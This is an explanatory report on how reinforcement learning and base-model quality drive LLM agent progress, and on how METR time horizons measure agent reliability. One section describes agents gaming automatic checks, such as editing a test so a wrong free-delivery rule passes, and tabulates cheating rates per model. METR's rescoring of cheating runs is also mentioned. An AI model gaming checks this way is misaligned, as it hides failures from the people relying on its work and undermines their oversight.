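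"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" describes a reinforcement learning recipe called ScaleRL and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours that used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted performance in the second half well. Many changes to the recipe affected only how fast the model approached its maximum performance, but others changed that maximum.

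A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, had a much higher performance ceiling and surpassed the smaller model using about a sixth as much RL compute. This is fairly direct evidence that a better starting model makes RL more productive. But the test problems resembled the training problems, so the curve can't predict how well an agent would do at a different kind of work.

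Ord studied RL's returns at a much larger scale, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Ord estimates that raising a model's score on AIME problems from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, or 100 times as much compute when the model answers. By this estimate, using ten times as much RL compute raises the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

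Ord also tried to compare RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times as much compute to answer questions improves a model about as much as the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations. If RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, six instead of three, then matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This figure combines several rough estimates from different tests, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

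The argument about compute is more secure. Increasing RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small part of training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 times the pretraining compute to 1.1 times. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute. A chart that xAI presented in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

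These calculations assume a fixed RL recipe. Khatri and colleagues showed that recipes differ a lot in both efficiency and maximum performance, and agents' progress in 2026 doesn't suggest that RL has reached a limit. Ord's figures are therefore more useful as a warning about scaling up the same recipe than as a forecast of what RL can contribute.

### One bit per attempt

Ord's explanation for the poor returns is that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token every time it makes a prediction. It has already learned to predict text quite well for most of the run, so each token tells it only about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, a whole attempt tells it at most 1 bit. The exact amount depends on the success rate,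 *p*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt that can only succeed or fail provides the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, because a success was already likely. Training away an agent's last few failures therefore takes many attempts.

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. At that length, RL provides less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens, or about 30,000 times less per token than pretraining. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour or two. RL on such a task would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token.

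Ord adds several caveats. These numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either stage. A developer can also award partial credit instead of only pass or fail. Perhaps most importantly, some information is worth more than the rest. A coding agent benefits from learning whether the shop's delivery repair worked, but mostly not from learning the exact wording of a hurried forum comment. RL's success with so few bits suggests that those bits are unusually useful.

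Ord expects a loss of breadth from RL. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even OpenAI. RL concentrates on the tasks that developers choose. DeepMind had hoped that training an agent on one Atari game would help it learn others faster, but the training usually made learning them harder.

There is some evidence for this concern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that when reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress sped up by 90% on the best ECI scores and 40% on METR's time horizons. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that RL training hadn't focused on. The test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, though, so it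 could have missed a real acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games also counts against the idea that heavy RL leaves models unable to handle anything new, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

### Same loss, different ability

Kaplan's figures, as reported by 机器之心, are scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. They show how much of a model's capability is not reflected in the base model's loss, which is measured before RL.

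| Earlier model | Later model | Change in loss | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | about 0 | 127 to 142.5 |
| GPT-4o | o3 | −0.002 | 127 to 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0 | 130 to 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.002 | 169.9 to 174.6 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, but it scored 137, 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound" on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

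In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss fell much faster than before, but progress on the ECI and METR's own capability index did not speed up to match. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's best model gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly moved, and another 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. OpenAI's score thus rose more slowly per year when pretraining improved most.

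METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model that can check its work and try another approach gains a lot from a long answer, whereas an older model might repeat itself. The two indices let models use tokens flexibly, so improving either ability raises the score. OpenAI could have improved its models' use of long answers first and pretraining later, and the index would have kept rising.

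Ord's work on the first reasoning models fits this explanation. Ord found that RL somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use about 30 times as many tokens.

METR calls this explanation a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. The explanation also requires that one kind of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up, which could be a coincidence or a result of OpenAI moving staff and compute between them. Giving all the models the same small limit on output tokens would be a good test. If METR is right, scores under that limit should rise slowly until early 2026 and then bend upward, much as the loss bends downward.

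### What "52%" means

Ivanov's regression tries to separate progress in base models from progress in everything that follows. It predicts each model's ECI score from two numbers, the loss of its base model and its release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × date

The constant *c* is the number of points that models gain per year if the loss stays the same. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0) for the 19 open-weight reasoning models in the study. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so *c* is 52% of their yearly gain (interval 35% to 75%).

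So if two of these models had base models with the same loss but came out a year apart, we would expect the newer one to score about 7 points higher. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

The date stands in for everything besides loss that improves over time, including fine-tuning and data that prepares a base model for agent work without lowering its loss on ordinary text, so the 52% doesn't measure RL's contribution alone. The other 48% may also include some of RL's contribution, because developers who are good at pretraining may also be good at RL.

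Another reason for caution is that open-weight developers train on the output of one another's models, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron. A small model can therefore improve at a fixed loss because another developer trained a better base model. If all base models stopped improving, that source of progress would eventually run out, and the rate of 6.9 points a year would probably fall.

Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models, especially if companies agreed to limit loss. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that progress at a fixed loss can be much faster. Scores rose at a rate of 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, and about 16 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. Both pairs include the switch to reasoning, which a company can make only once. But Claude Fable 5.1 came out about two months after Fable 5 and scored almost 5 points higher with nearly the same loss, so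 such gains didn't end with the switch. These are a few selected pairs on a different version of the index, and they can't replace a regression on closed models.

### How much a better base model is worth

Better pretraining and more RL also seem to provide some of the same improvements, so their gains don't simply add up. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, Astra's lower loss alone would put it at about 178 points, compared with GPT-4o's 127. Astra actually scored 176.4, even though it also had a great deal of RL, which added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. This comparison is rough because it extrapolates from only two models, and later points on the index may be harder to earn.

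The cleanest comparison would apply the same RL to base models that differ only in loss. Anthropic came fairly close with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which went through post-training in the same batch. Fable's loss is 0.006 (about 2.5%) lower, and its score is 2 points higher, at 179.4. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable but scored 175.8, below Opus. Over a few months, differences in post-training can outweigh a small difference in the base model.

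A better base model probably matters more over several years, because it raises the performance limit that RL approaches and supplies steps that RL can combine. How soon an agent needs one depends on its work. Larsen and colleagues suggest that today's base models may already be good enough to yield a superhuman AI researcher. This is at least plausible, since base models have read a lot of code and software can check many of the results. An agent that decides on refunds may gain little from more RL on code, and would gain more from a base model that understood customers better.

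## How reliable the resulting agents are

A better base model and more RL raise an agent's scores, but a company deciding which work to give an agent also needs to know how often it fails and on which tasks. METR's time horizons are the most direct evidence of how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### How METR gets from test runs to hours

METR typically has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. According to Fithian, METR couldn't get a valid time this way for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those before it fits the curve.

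The results depend partly on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The models hadn't changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

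METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. This became a bigger problem as agents improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two models at opposite ends of that interval would be more than a year of progress apart.

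### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which include much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

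A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year. If GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra had one of 40 hours in September 2026, the doubling time between them was about 3.7 months, which is at least consistent with the 3.6-month figure.

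Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. So software agents improved faster than a well-informed forecaster expected, even though she had allowed for some acceleration.

Agents did much worse on work that needs judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal makes the broader claim that no model met the standard on judgement-heavy work. The narrower account is safer because the test covered only one kind of task. A verdict of "not useful" also doesn't show whether the newest models came closer than older ones.

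In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is somewhat more detailed than the verdict on the evaluations, but it still doesn't show how fast the models are improving.

### From half the time to nearly always

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if somebody can check its work and throw away the failures. For a job without such checks, a company would want to know the agent's 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time.

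The simplest way to estimate it is to assume a constant failure rate. The agent then faces the same risk of ruining the task in every minute of human working time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, because the agent has to get through two stretches that each have a 50% chance. Solving for *t* gives

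t = h × log₂(1/p)

At p = 0.8, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. At p = 0.99, it is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Agents' measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, puts them at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. For GPT-5, METR first reported 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025), a ratio of less than a fifth. The next table compares a constant failure rate with a METR-style curve drawn through those two figures.

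| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, GPT-5 would succeed 0.1% of the time if its failure rate were constant, but 13% of the time on METR's type of curve. Agents are therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and more reliable on very long ones.

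The last row of the table is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If the curve keeps its shape as horizons grow, agents will reach higher reliability on tasks of a given length after a delay. METR has found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would reach it 22 months after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, or 29 months after on METR's type of curve. On the same assumptions, an agent that can finish a week's work half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, or up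 to 9 minutes on METR's type of curve.

### Long tasks or hard tasks

Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, but rejected this in 2026, concluding that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. An agent that completed the first hour without failing would then be less likely to fail in the second. This would fit the measured horizons, but Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the horizons would look the same even if the failure rate did not fall during a task.

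Suppose half the tasks of every length are easier and half are harder, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each kind. Its 50% horizon is ten hours on the easier tasks and 30 minutes on the harder ones. After two hours, the agent has failed at almost all the harder tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier ones. The overall failure rate therefore appears to drop, even though the rate on each task stays constant. For the mixture as a whole, the 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, about a fifth as long.

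Running the same task several times helps tell these explanations apart. If the outcome depended only on chance and task length, repeated runs would disagree fairly often. Fithian calculates that, under METR's usual assumption of independent runs, about 40% of the sets of runs should have contained both successes and failures, but only 17% did. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

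This pattern limits what a company gains from retrying tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the third of tasks with mixed results, a second attempt would raise the overall chance from 50% to only 58%. The online shop would do better to find out which repairs its agent can handle than to run every repair twice.

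Zhao also derives a test for whether risk changes during a task. If the failure rate stays constant during each task, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of risk either way. Similarly, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was only about 2.4 times shorter. Taken literally, this means the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion.

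That reading holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A longer task can therefore be harder from the beginning, and results recorded only at the end can't show when the errors started.

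The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential and logistic curves to models' results on mathematical programming problems, and got closely matching rankings and similar horizons. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning breaks down. A company can use either curve if it only wants the best available agent, but it should measure the failure rate directly if it wants to know how often the agent will fail on a ten-minute job.

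### How much the hours mean

Fithian questions the conversion from human time to difficulty, since difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on its software tasks well, even where the number of hours is misleading.

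The harder problem is tasks longer than METR's older ones, which went up to about 30 hours. Fithian warns that the conversion could become flat or steep again for these longer tasks. If a 20-hour task and a 60-hour task were about equally difficult for AI, a small improvement could triple a model's horizon. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week lies in this range, so it is less certain than the earlier growth from minutes to hours.

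Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian cites METR's own work on understanding videos and a study of economically useful tasks, both of which found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. For a customer service agent, "a two-hour horizon" might have little meaning, because a two-minute decision about an unusual refund could be harder than an hour of routine letters.

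METR's human timings add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Benchmark hours and company hours

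*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a sharper challenge by comparing time horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converts the ECI score of each company's model into an expected METR horizon, then compares that with the length of task the model completes inside the company. At 80% success, the expected horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google. The whole field's estimated frontier on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

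The larger ratios come partly from comparing mismatched models. Switching from the frontier to the company's own model reduces the gap by a factor of about four, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, though they still compare quantities that differ in several ways.

The benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation. Naam derived the horizons from ECI scores, not from running those models on METR's tasks, and METR called its measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable. The human times also measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project and says this probably overstates how long an expert would need. If an experienced employee needed a third of the time, a 30-minute METR task would be a 10-minute task inside the company, and this alone would account for a factor of three.

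METR's tasks also differ from real work. METR notes that most months-long human projects require collaboration, whereas its tasks are self-contained and never involve a back-and-forth with a person. It has found, too, that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

Naam's addendum takes up the objection that some tasks are impossible, which could matter more than it seems. If 10% of requests inside a company were bound to fail because a file was missing or the instructions were contradictory, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for GPT-5, that would more than halve its 80% horizon. If about 19% were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 33, which is the entire gap that Naam finds for OpenAI, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than half. Comparing 50%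 horizons would therefore be a better test of whether agents really struggle with longer work.

Even so, failures of this kind are real, since a good employee would notice the missing file and ask for it. Naam's comparison is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent, but much weaker evidence that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

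### Reworded and enlarged puzzles

Critics have often argued that language models succeed by recognizing familiar problems and fail when the problem changes. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in grade-school mathematics questions. All the models they tested did worse when the numbers changed, although the reasoning required was the same. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average, lowered scores by up to 65%.

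A year later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues enlarged puzzles instead of rewording them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size.

The failures were real, but they could happen without a sudden loss of reasoning. A tower of ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without an error only 36% of the time. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would practically never succeed. Long answers can also exceed a model's output limit. An agent that can run code can avoid both problems by writing a short program that lists the moves for any number of disks.

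These studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the weaknesses they found have since shrunk considerably. Recognition of familiar questions can't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Zhao's experiments suggest that a milder length effect remains, at least in open models, because the same steps became less accurate when they were part of a longer task. An agent repairing the shop's delivery bug is now more likely to make a small mistake somewhere in a long session than to fail because a variable was renamed.

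Agents also still misread what people want. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

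### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent can also satisfy an automatic check dishonestly. It might change the test so that the wrong free-delivery rule passes, instead of correcting the rule. This is worse for the shop than an ordinary failure, because the tests pass and nobody knows to look for the mistake.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat across 25 test scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

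| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 1,000 runs like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The best results show that training agents with RL doesn't have to make them cheat often. But Google made models near both ends of the list, so a buyer can't judge an agent's honesty by its developer.

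The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and ordinary work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. The tracker is also too new to show whether cheating has declined over time. Even a 0.8% rate matters for work that requires 99% reliability, because undetected cheating at that rate would use up most of the 1% of failures allowed.

### Whether the gap with open-ended work is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked quickly, and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people's habits and in organisations than on capability.

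RL works best with automatic checks, which is an obvious reason for such a gap. METR found time horizons of about a week on software tasks but poor results in designing evaluations, which fits this explanation. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks wasn't surprising, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand it.

A test on ordinary office work gave a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A high average on benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept. But this test, like METR's, shows a gap at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

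The strongest reply, from Todd (2026) in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, is that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify and is improving at nearly all of them. One example is conceptual reasoning in philosophy, which researchers now measure with a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments.

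Todd also regards verifiability as a matter of degree. The shop can't check a refund decision with a test suite, but it could see three weeks later whether the customer complained or came back. Training on such results would be possible but slow, with about 17 rounds of feedback a year. Skills learned from checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

The two sides partly disagree about what "growing" means. Suppose open-ended horizons double as fast as verifiable ones but lag them by two years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the verifiable horizon would always be about 100 times as long. If it were 40 hours this year, the open-ended horizon would be 24 minutes. A year later, the two would be 400 hours and 4 hours. The difference in hours would have grown tenfold, while the lag would still be two years.

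Naam's ratio of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months of progress, which is surprisingly close to Todd's couple of years. However, Naam finds that the ratio isn't constant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, it would support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

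Todd's reply is weakest for research, where judgement may matter most. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing might be improving more slowly than average, though probably still quickly. METR tested models on evaluation design and philosophical arguments, which draw on much the same skills, and the models fell short on both.

Todd thinks discovering more efficient learning algorithms could close the gap sooner, perhaps within a year, because researchers can test whether a new algorithm works. Agents are already good at running such tests. But they would also need to decide which ideas deserve an expensive trial and which results to believe, and Mythos 5's poor choices on a research task were of this kind.
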